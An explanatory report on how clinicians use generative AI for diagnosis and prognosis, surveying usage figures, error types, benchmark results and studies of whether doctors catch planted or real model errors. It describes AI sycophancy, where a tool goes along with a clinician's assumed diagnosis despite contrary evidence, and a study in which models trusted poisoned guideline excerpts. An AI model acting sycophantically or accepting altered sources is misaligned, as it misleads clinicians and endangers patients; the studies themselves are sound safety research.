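# Using Generative AI Safely in Clinical Diagnosis and Prognosis

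## How clinicians use generative AI, and what hallucination means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request, usually typed into a chat window. Text generators use a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that generates an answer piece by piece. Clinicians now use LLM-based tools to look up evidence, draft notes, suggest diagnoses and compare treatments. Older medical AI mostly does one job on one kind of data, such as marking a suspicious area on a mammogram or predicting which ward patient will deteriorate. Scott, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2025) that an LLM can attempt tks nobody built it for. This makes LLMs useful but hard to test, because a good score on one task does not show that the model will do well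 on a similar one.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision the clinician makes. It is much older than LLMs; the drug-interaction warning on a prescribing screen is one example. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) ranks LLMs among the most rapidly adopted clinical decision support tools in history.

### Who uses the tools, and for what

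The firmest numbers come from usage data for OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians. A study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, examined how US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used the service. Its monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the paper, *When the answer will be there* (2026), gives totals of 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, and about 271 million questions.

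Just over half of the questions (51.9%) were about clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up a third of physicians' questions, and diagnosis fewer than one in seven. The researchers used an LLM to sort the questions, so any sorting errors affect these shares. Nonalgorithmic reports that clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, the highest. Some of this is probably an artefact of the categories, since emergency physicians routinely treat problems that belong to other specialties. Still, clinicians are least able to spot a wrong answer when the subject is unfamiliar. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce.

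Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform, as the French-language blog iamedicale notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026). The researchers measured only use of the platform, not whether its answers were right or whether patients did better.

The share of US physicians who use an LLM is harder to estimate because most surveys ask about "AI" in general. The American Medical Association (AMA) questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, and 72% of those who answered the item had at least one AI application in their practice. That figure includes applications for translation and billing codes. Two narrower items better indicate LLM use. In the same survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis,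 up from 12%.

Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals that has its own AI tools, found that 63% of the physicians it surveyed around the start of 2026 used AI in practice, up from 47% in spring 2025. It warns that its sample may not represent the profession. Vaidya reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) that by November 2026 more than half of physicians in a new Doximity survey used AI daily. The figure was 37% in the two earlier surveys combined.

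Other estimates are higher. NBC News reported that about 65% of US doctors used OpenEvidence in April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* describes a seven-country survey of 1,165 physicians in which 92% used generative AI in clinical practice. A cautious estimate from these figures is that between two fifths and two thirds of US physicians were putting clinical questions to an LLM by the spring of 2026, and that the share has grown since.

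Clinicians use several kinds of generative AI product. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 83% of the physicians in the EMARKETER survey used, are open to anyone and have no information about the patient beyond what the clinician types. Clinician chatbots restrict full access to medical professionals or draw on medical literature. The best known, OpenEvidence, attaches citations to its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, free to verified US professionals. Other tools work inside the patient record, such as AI Consult, which reviews visits in the background at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. Spichak, a correspondent for the publisher JMIR, describes hospitals rolling out "co-pilots" for physicians on top of general-purpose LLMs.

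With a chatbot, the clinician decides what to type, so a finding left out of the question cannot influence the answer. A tool built into the patient record can read the chart directly and raise a warning without being prompted.

### How a model produces an answer, and why it can be false

When a clinician asks for the starting dose of a drug in a patient with kidney failure, the program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, using billions of numerical weights that were adjusted during training to predict text well. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

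Developers train models further on answers that people or automated graders have rated, and current models often write out long intermediate reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Both raise accuracy, but the basic loop stays the same, and no step in it checks whether a finished sentence is true.

A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. Where its training text covers a subject thoroughly and consistently, the most likely continuation is usually also true. Where coverage is thin or outdated, as with a rare disease or a guideline that changed last year, the most likely continuation is still a well-formed medical sentence, with a drug name and a dose, but may be false. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) trace false medical output to noisy patient records, outdated guidance,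 and too few examples of rare conditions and under-represented patients. They add that models often express more certainty than their accuracy warrants.

An LLM produces a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. This matters because clinicians are used to judging advice partly by how it sounds. When a trainee doesn't know enough, they hesitate or misuse a term and the supervisor notices, but LLM output has few such cues.

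Many clinical products try to close the gap with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model then answers from both, usually with citations. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes OpenEvidence as working this way with curated sources. The method helps with outdated knowledge because the operator can add a new guideline without retraining the model. But the search may return the wrong document, and even when it finds the right one, the model may misstate the contents. According to iamedicale's summary, the editorial published with the *JAMA* study made the point that a citation does not guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

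### Four ways an answer can fail

A hallucination is generated content that seems plausible but is false or not supported by the patient's record or the medical evidence. Kim and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any misleading medical content, including outdated advice and incomplete reasoning.

Even under the narrow definition, people can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In one example from their paper, a note records that a patient denied "edema", the medical term for swelling from trapped fluid, and the model's summary states that she denied leg swelling. They mark this as a hallucination because edema can occur anywhere in the body, but many ward doctors would accept it as a paraphrase. Anyone comparing published error rates needs to know how the annotators handled such cases.

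It helps to separate four failures, because a check that catches one of them can miss the next.

The simplest kind of hallucination is invention, which is what most people mean by the term. For example, a clinician asks about recent trials of a new cancer drug, and the answer cites a phase III trial showing 90% efficacy when no such trial exists. A clinician who looks for the trial will discover this quickly.

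Omission is an error in which the tool leaves out a finding, diagnosis or action that the case required. For example, a tool asked about a 74-year-old with a new headache and jaw pain on chewing might accurately discuss tension headache and a jaw joint disorder but never mention giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if treated late. Fact-checking each sentence of that answer would not reveal the omission. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors when Wu and colleagues tested LLMs on specialist consultation cases, so "hallucination" is a poor name for the full range of dangerous errors.

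Another type of error is faulty reasoning from true facts. Kim and colleagues reproduce a test question about a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease, for whom a model recommended tetracycline. Tetracyclines do treat Lyme disease, but the recommendation was wrong for this patient because doctors generally avoid these drugs in pregnancy, and amoxicillin is both safe and effective. A reader who checked only whether tetracycline works against Lyme disease would miss the error.

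In the fourth failure, the tool's response follows the hypothesis implied in the clinician's question and does not account for the evidence against it. For example, a clinician asks which antibiotic suits a patient's pneumonia and pastes in results that point to heart failure, and the tool names a reasonable antibiotic for pneumonia. Researchers call this sycophancy when it reflects a model's general tendency to go along with its user, and Kim and colleagues liken it to confirmation bias. It may be the hardest of the four failures for the clinician to notice, because the answer matches what they already believed.

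### What it means to inform an opinion

A clinical opinion on diagnosis gives the candidate explanations in rough order of probability, the findings for and against each, the dangerous possibilities that the clinician must rule out even if they are unlikely, and the test or observation that would best tell the candidates apart. It concerns something already true of the patient, so a biopsy, a culture or a few weeks of waiting can often show whether it was right.

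A prognosis is a prediction that needs a defined outcome, a time span, an assumption about treatment and a probability. For example, a 78-year-old with heart failure might have a 30% chance of dying within a year if she stays on her current drugs. The estimate is hard to use if any of those parts is missing. If she is alive a year later, that doesn't show the 30% was wrong. Clinicians can only judge such estimates over many patients, by checking whether about 30 in every 100 people given that figure died within the year. A bad prognostic estimate may therefore never be detected, whereas a single case can reveal that a tool's statement about a diagnosis was false.

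In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, the AMA distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine itself. OpenAI's clinician product similarly leaves clinicians responsible for care decisions. This makes it fairly clear who is accountable for the result, but less clear how decisions are made in practice, because a clinician can be fully responsible for a decision they copied from the AI.

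A more useful test is whether the clinician could defend the decision without the tool's answer. The tool informed the clinician's opinion if it pointed to a finding in the chart or a passage in a guideline, and the clinician looked at that evidence and changed their mind because of it. Regardless of who signed the note, the tool replaced the clinician's opinion if the only reason for the decision is that the tool recommended it.

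### Automation bias, and two rates that measure reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have led to a different conclusion. It includes cases where a clinician drops a concern because the tool raised no alarm. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of a Stanford-Harvard review of the field, describes several studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI.

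The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, also harms patients, so researchers measure both. Among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool was right, the adoption rate (RAIR in papers) is the share in which the clinician took the tool's answer. Among cases where the clinician was first right and the tool was wrong, the resistance rate (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

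An invented example shows how they combine. A clinician answers 100 cases alone and gets 70 right. The tool is right on 20 of the 30 that the clinician missed, and wrong on 10 of the 70 that the clinician got right. After seeing the tool's answers, the clinician switches on 15 of those 20 cases, an adoption rate of 75%, and holds firm on 6 of those 10, a resistance rate of 60%. If nothing else changes, the final score is

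70 + (0.75 × 20) − (0.40 × 10) = 81.

The tool alone would have scored 80. By working with it, the clinician got one more case right than by accepting its every answer, and eleven more than by working alone. Either rate can mislead on its own. A clinician who accepts every answer has a perfect adoption rate and a resistance rate of zero, and one who ignores every answer has the reverse. Measuring either rate also requires clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, which they rarely do in ordinary practice.

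Three safeguards can keep a tool's error from reaching the patient. The first is the clinician's skill and judgement, including knowledge of how these tools fail. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received no training on AI, and only 11% of those who had received some described it as a lot. The second is a structured process for each use, which sets out what to ask, when to ask it and how to check the answer. The third is control by the organisation, which can test a tool before approving it and monitor its performance afterwards. This control is weak in many places. Only 8% of the physicians in Doximity's earlier survey called their institution's decision-making on AI clear and understood its policies, and according to Handler, the popularity of OpenEvidence shows that doctors often bypass their IT departments.

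## How often the tools are wrong, and in what ways

Published error rates for generative AI tools range from under 2% to over 80%, and much of that variation comes from what researchers chose to count. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, gives no pooled rate because the sources differ in their models, settings, outcome measures and definitions of hallucination.

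### Why there is no single error rate

Two studies of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, show that hallucination rates depend heavily on whether they count sentences or whole notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in notes GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. The rates per note could be the same, because Asgari and colleagues counted 191 hallucinated sentences across 450 notes. If no note contained more than one, 42% of their notes had a hallucination. Clinicians sign whole notes, so the rate per note is usually the one to ask a vendor for.

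Severity scores can change how an error rate is interpreted just as much. Only a third of the emergency summaries were free of errors, but the errors averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7, and just three reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm.

How often a model hallucinates also depends on the information it is given. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested an AI reviewer on the same 213 prescriptions with and without reference text from the drugs' package inserts. Without the text, the reviewer hallucinated on 19.7% of the prescriptions, mostly by giving wrong dosing advice or inventing drug interactions. Adding the text cut this to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

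Different models hallucinate at different rates on the same questions. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* compares four chatbots on patient education about heart failure, using 108 answers from each. DeepSeek hallucinated in 5.6% of answers, ChatGPT in 7.4%, Copilot in 9.3% and Perplexity in 14.8%. With so few answers per chatbot, the differences between adjacent rates could be due to chance. Perplexity had the highest rate even though it searches the web before it answers, so a search step doesn't guarantee a low rate.

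### NOHARM: advice on specialist questions

The NOHARM benchmark, which Wu and colleagues describe in *First, do NOHARM*, is the most informative measurement for a clinician who wants advice on managing a patient. Its cases began as electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist and the specialist answers from the chart. Physicians picked 149 candidates from a database of 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care and altered incidental details to protect patients' identities. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties. Unlike exam questions, the cases keep much of the distracting detail and many of the gaps in context found in real consultations.

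For each case, the team used eight LLMs to list things a physician might plausibly do, both good and bad, and merged the duplicates. This left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a particular dose. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that the physician should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant that the physician should not take it, so recommending it was an error of commission. The team counted an error as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

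The tools answer in free text, and another LLM matches each answer to the list of actions. The team checked this grader against three physicians on 1,410 labels. It agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Wu and colleagues describe a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma who had a severe reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. The answer from GPT-5.5 was to cancel the next dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. The answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was to go ahead with a slower infusion after steroids and antihistamines. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, but its monitoring schedule and stopping rule make it look careful, so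 a generalist could easily accept it.

The main analysis covered 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Following a system's advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the lowest rates among the clinical tools. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) give the range for general models as 8.9% (GPT-5.5) to 24.5% (Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025). The cases were hard enough that a physician had asked a specialist for help, so Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in treating these figures as the share of all health answers that could cause severe harm. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as how often harm happens in real care.

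They also scored a plan of doing nothing in every case, which carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Withholding advice can therefore harm patients too, but doing nothing is a weak comparison, since a primary care physician with no specialist or chatbot to consult would still do something.

Most of the severe errors were omissions, and the benchmark's main score shows how a single one can sink an otherwise good answer. Precision (P) is the share of the recommended actions that experts rated appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer covered. Both weight mild, moderate and severe items 1, 8 and 24. The score combines them:

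F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An invented case has five appropriate actions, of which one is severe to omit, two are moderate and two are mild. Their weights add up to 24 + 16 + 2 = 42. An answer that omits only the severe one and recommends nothing inappropriate can be correct in every sentence and has perfect precision, but its recall is 18/42, or 43%, and its F1 is 0.60.

Some of these omissions matter less than they seem to. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a clinician might arrange without being told, and the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The omission rate is best read as how often care would go wrong if clinicians treated the answers as complete.

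#### Clinical tools, rewording and second models

The clinical tools outperformed general models under every prompt the team tried, but the team found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. Phull (2026) announces his company's result in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*. The announcement's comparison with general models is consistent with the paper, but the result is little help to a hospital choosing between clinical tools.

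The clinical tools did not lead in every study. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues that found the reverse order on medical benchmarks. Wu and colleagues ran their own automated tests through a programming interface. When they tested products by hand on the 100 basic cases, scores were lower wherever they could compare the two methods. They ran the tests on different dates, which may explain some of the gap, but the product on a clinician's screen may still do worse than its published score.

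To test stability, specialists chose ten changes to each case that affected how it was presented but not what the right advice was, such as adding an item of past medical history. This produced 1,000 variants. Every model did worse on them, though the clinical tools declined less than the general ones. A tool may therefore give a good answer about one patient and a worse one about a nearly identical patient whose referral mentions an old knee operation.

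Having a second model review the first one's answer sometimes helped, but the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. Review by a different model beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average. Models from different companies seem to make partly different mistakes.

The cases are text-only outpatient problems, mostly puzzling and not urgent, and specialists at academic centres did most of the rating. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the tools perform in an emergency department or on a simple sore throat. Wu and colleagues ran the automated tests in May and June 2026, so the published figures do not cover models released since. They maintain a public leaderboard for newer systems and keep 70% of the cases private, so that training a model on the published cases does little to raise its score on the rest. The paper also includes a randomised study of physicians,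 which is relevant to when to consult a tool.

### Faulty reasoning and incomplete lists of diagnoses

In the late-2025 version of their study, which covered 11 models, Kim and colleagues traced 64% to 72% of the residual hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing medical facts. If that holds for the tools clinicians use now, looking up each fact in an answer would miss most of the errors.

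Physicians in the study also annotated model answers about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put clinical events in order, interpret laboratory results and work out the diagnosis. Prompting models to reason step by step and giving them search results both lowered hallucination rates, but neither eliminated hallucinations. Search helped less when a model failed to reconcile the retrieved text with what it had learned in training.

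In the early-2025 version of Kim and colleagues' paper, LLMs built for medicine often did worse than the newest general ones. These results seem to contradict NOHARM's, but the two studies tested different kinds of "medical AI". Kim and colleagues tested models such as Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which researchers had made by training older models further on medical text, while NOHARM's clinical tools search medical sources when a user asks a question.

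Omissions are also a problem in diagnosis. A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 found that models were better at naming a final diagnosis than at producing an open differential, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Clinicians most need that list early, before the decisive test result is back. A high score for final diagnoses may therefore be a poor measure of a tool's value when a patient first arrives.

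### Notes and summaries of the record

Errors in summaries matter because clinicians, and increasingly other AI tools, use the summaries for diagnosis and prognosis. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments on 25 consultation transcripts, changing the prompt or workflow each time. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

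| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999, in the notes | 49,590, in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to cause harm. This is true per error, but in total there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations (last row, calculated from their counts).

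Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. A doctor who takes over the patient the following week wasn't in the consultation, so they can't spot a false plan from memory.

The prompt greatly affected the number of errors. In one comparison, a revised prompt with stricter style rules cut major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten across the 25 notes. Instructing the model to extract a list of facts before writing raised major hallucinations from four to 25, although it sounds safer. The overall averages include these failed experiments, so a well-tuned product should do better. However, the team was testing prompts from its own product. It also cites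 earlier research in which notes written by humans averaged one error and four omissions, so the right comparison is with human notes rather than perfect ones.

Summarising a whole hospital record is harder than summarising one conversation. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, about a summarising tool in its Epic patient records system. Bodanki and colleagues split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims, about 60 per summary. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

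The headline figure needs careful interpretation because it counts claims flagged by an automated detector. The researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it disagreed with physicians on about nine of 295 claims. If all those disagreements were in the same direction, the true rate would be nearer 9% or 15%, depending on the direction. Yesil Science also calls the flagged claims "fabricated", which is a stronger word than the detector's results can support.

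On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so the share of useful information it missed may be lower than 94%. But a reader of the summary can't tell whether the tool used the one note that mentioned a previous bleed.

Results from other hospitals vary. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions in which senior physicians found more inaccuracies in hospital summaries that began as AI drafts than in those that physicians wrote. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that a tool Stanford built itself had rare hallucinations, some omissions and generally low risk.

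### When the question contains a false detail

The highest published error rates come from tests in which researchers deliberately gave the model false information. For *Multi model assurance analysis*, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* cites a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The team counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it.

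The rate ranged from 50% to 82% across six models. According to Medical Economics (2025), a distilled version of DeepSeek did worst and GPT-4o did best, at 53%. Making the models' word choices less random made no significant difference.

The researchers then added one line to the prompt warning the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate at which models accepted invented details fell from 66% to 44%, a reduction of a third, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%, a reduction of more than half. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Eyal Klang, a senior author, describes this as cutting errors nearly in half, which overstates the average reduction. The warning is easy to add and worth including in a prompt, but even with it GPT-4o, the best model, still accepted almost a quarter of the invented details.

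These percentages apply only when the question contains something false, so they can't be compared with the rates for notes or consultations. Clinicians don't invent laboratory tests, but their questions can still contain false information, because clinicians mistype drug names and old misdiagnoses stay in charts for years.

In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues examined false claims in clinical notes and on social media. The paper is the subject of Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie*. Klang told HIT Consultant (2026) that models can accept confident medical language as true by default, and that the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. A false statement in a polished discharge note is therefore especially likely to be accepted. HIT Consultant adds that a summarising tool could then copy the error into the next document, where it would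 appear to have a second source.

Retrieval is open to the same failure. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 cases. In each case, the models chose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful alteration. They picked the altered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worst on the changes that matter most for safety, such as a deleted allergy, a removed warning or a wrong dose, where they picked the altered copy in 54% to 62% of tests. Outdated and badly copied guidelines are common enough, although few clinicians will meet a sabotaged one.

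### What newer models have changed

The tools have improved, but unevenly. GPT-5.5's rate of potential severe harm on NOHARM is little more than a third of Llama 4 Maverick's, but different companies built the two models, so the gap doesn't reflect progress over time alone. The note-writing results of Asgari and Kornblith come from GPT-4 and probably overstate how often current models invent things in a short note. The Mount Sinai record summaries suggest that the problem persists in longer, messier tasks.

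Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, hallucinated more than the older GPT-4o on the same cases with planted details. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks*, also replayed 500 emergency cases with 32 different sociodemographic labels attached to the patient. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's had. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (October 2026) described research in which advanced models fell short on key measures of medical safety and trustworthiness.

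### What a clinician should expect

Omissions are the most common error. Most omissions in notes are minor, but most of the severe errors in management advice are also omissions. Hallucinations are less common, but a larger share of them can change care. They are most worth checking for in the plan section of a note and in advice on doses, interactions and contraindications, especially for a patient on several drugs.

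Clinicians can catch some errors by checking the output against another source. An invented test appears in no reference, a false negation contradicts the patient's own account, and reading a cited source shows whether it supports the claim. Faulty reasoning is harder to catch because the individual statements may be true, and the clinician must judge whether they justify the recommendation for this patient.

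Omissions leave no visible sign in the tool's answer, whether the tool left out a diagnosis or didn't open a note. When the tool relies on a false detail in the chart, its answer matches the chart, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

Running the tool again can expose some errors. The Mount Sinai researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries and found that only 37.9% of the pairs matched in meaning. A finding that appears in one version but not the other is worth looking up in the record. Agreement between two versions is less informative, because both can leave out the same thing.

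## How many errors clinicians catch, and what difference skill makes

An error in a tool's answer harms the patient only if the clinician fails to catch it. Researchers usually study how often that happens by giving clinicians advice with known errors and recording what they do. Few studies have measured this directly with LLMs so far. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, of which only five were empirical studies or model evaluations.

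### Trained physicians and planted errors

The most direct test of qualified doctors is a randomised vignette study from Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026). In a vignette study, clinicians answer written cases instead of treating real patients. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, and for each case could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both.

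Half of the physicians got the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's entry in a public registry, describes these errors as subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing the findings for and against each, for their top choice, and for up to three sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

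Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the cases in the flawed-advice group came with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses would come from the three cases with flawed advice, where it would be about 29 points. Physicians would still have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. This rough estimate includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

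The trial was small, with 22 physicians in each group instead of the planned 25, and it had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians who saw flawed advice did worse than those who saw good advice, but the trial can't show whether they did worse than they would have with no advice. The 14-point gap could partly reflect the benefit of good advice and partly the harm of flawed advice.

Every participant in the trial had AI training, so the trial can't show whether training affects automation bias, although Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, interprets it as showing that training made no difference. The trial does show that a 20-hour course is not enough to make flawed advice harmless.

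### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The Pakistani physicians' task was to make diagnoses, not to look for errors. Clinicians might catch more errors when their only task is to judge the AI's answer. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tests this with general practice trainees at four centres in China.

This study used errors that ChatGPT-4o had made itself. The researchers gave it 386 questions from a Chinese general practice examination, and senior GPs checked the output. They found 74 wrong answers and 13 right answers with faulty explanations. Trainees then marked a selection of the answers, half of them right and half wrong, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers held group sessions to stop the trainees from looking things up.

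The median trainee accepted 86% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, so they rejected about a quarter of the wrong answers. Average accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers also calculated a measure called sensitivity, or d′, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general habit of trusting or doubting:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right answers that the trainee accepted, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The trainees averaged 0.39. With a d′ that low, even someone with the ideal balance of trust and doubt would judge only about 58% of answers correctly. Telling these trainees to be more suspicious would do little good, because they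 would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

The trainees' accuracy was lowest on questions about clinical cases, so they were least able to spot errors where ChatGPT made them most often. Experts judged 44% of its answers to these questions correct, compared with 80% overall.

The results may not carry over to other doctors. The trainees were 26 years old on average, about half were unfamiliar with AI, and they had no references to check. The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which could mean five perfect scores or five people who ticked "correct" every time.

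Qualified physicians did somewhat better in a study of research abstracts, which Yesil (2026) describes in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*. Twenty emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians at four German hospitals each read four abstracts that GPT-5 wrote in Thinking mode. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false claims backed by plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones, so they rejected 17 false abstracts, or 43%.

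Physicians accepted true abstracts 78% of the time and false ones 58% of the time, so Yesil's claim that doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones is too strong. Still, the sample is so small that the gap could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.85, and a ratio of 1 would mean the physicians could not tell true abstracts from false ones. They also gave true and false abstracts similar marks for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar, so the quality of the writing was no guide to whether an abstract was true.

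In a more hopeful study from Singapore, *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation* (Leong, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025), 21 senior anaesthesia residents reviewed feedback from a customised version of GPT-4. The residents labelled hallucinations in 15% of the responses they reviewed and examiners in 23%, a difference that could be due to chance. Leong and colleagues take this as a sign that experienced learners can spot major hallucinations about as well as examiners.

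The evidence for that is weak. The study had no reference standard (an agreed correct answer to score against), so nobody knows how many hallucinations there were to find. Examiners also labelled "deviations", departures from usual practice that were unlikely to cause harm, at more than twice the residents' rate (67.5% against 31%). Experts may notice more minor problems, or they may have stricter views about usual practice.

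### What doctors correct in real documents

Doctors who have just treated a patient know things that no vignette contains, and this seems to help with some errors much more than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children to discharge documents that staff put together from standard templates or that an LLM drafted and a doctor reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with LLM drafts.

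This study examined errors the model made itself, not planted ones. The researchers compared the model's drafts with the final documents. Doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%), but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

A plausible explanation is that an invented symptom conflicts with what the doctor remembers of the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation still looks normal in a medical document. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A wrong expansion reads well, so the doctor has to think back to the original note to notice the error.

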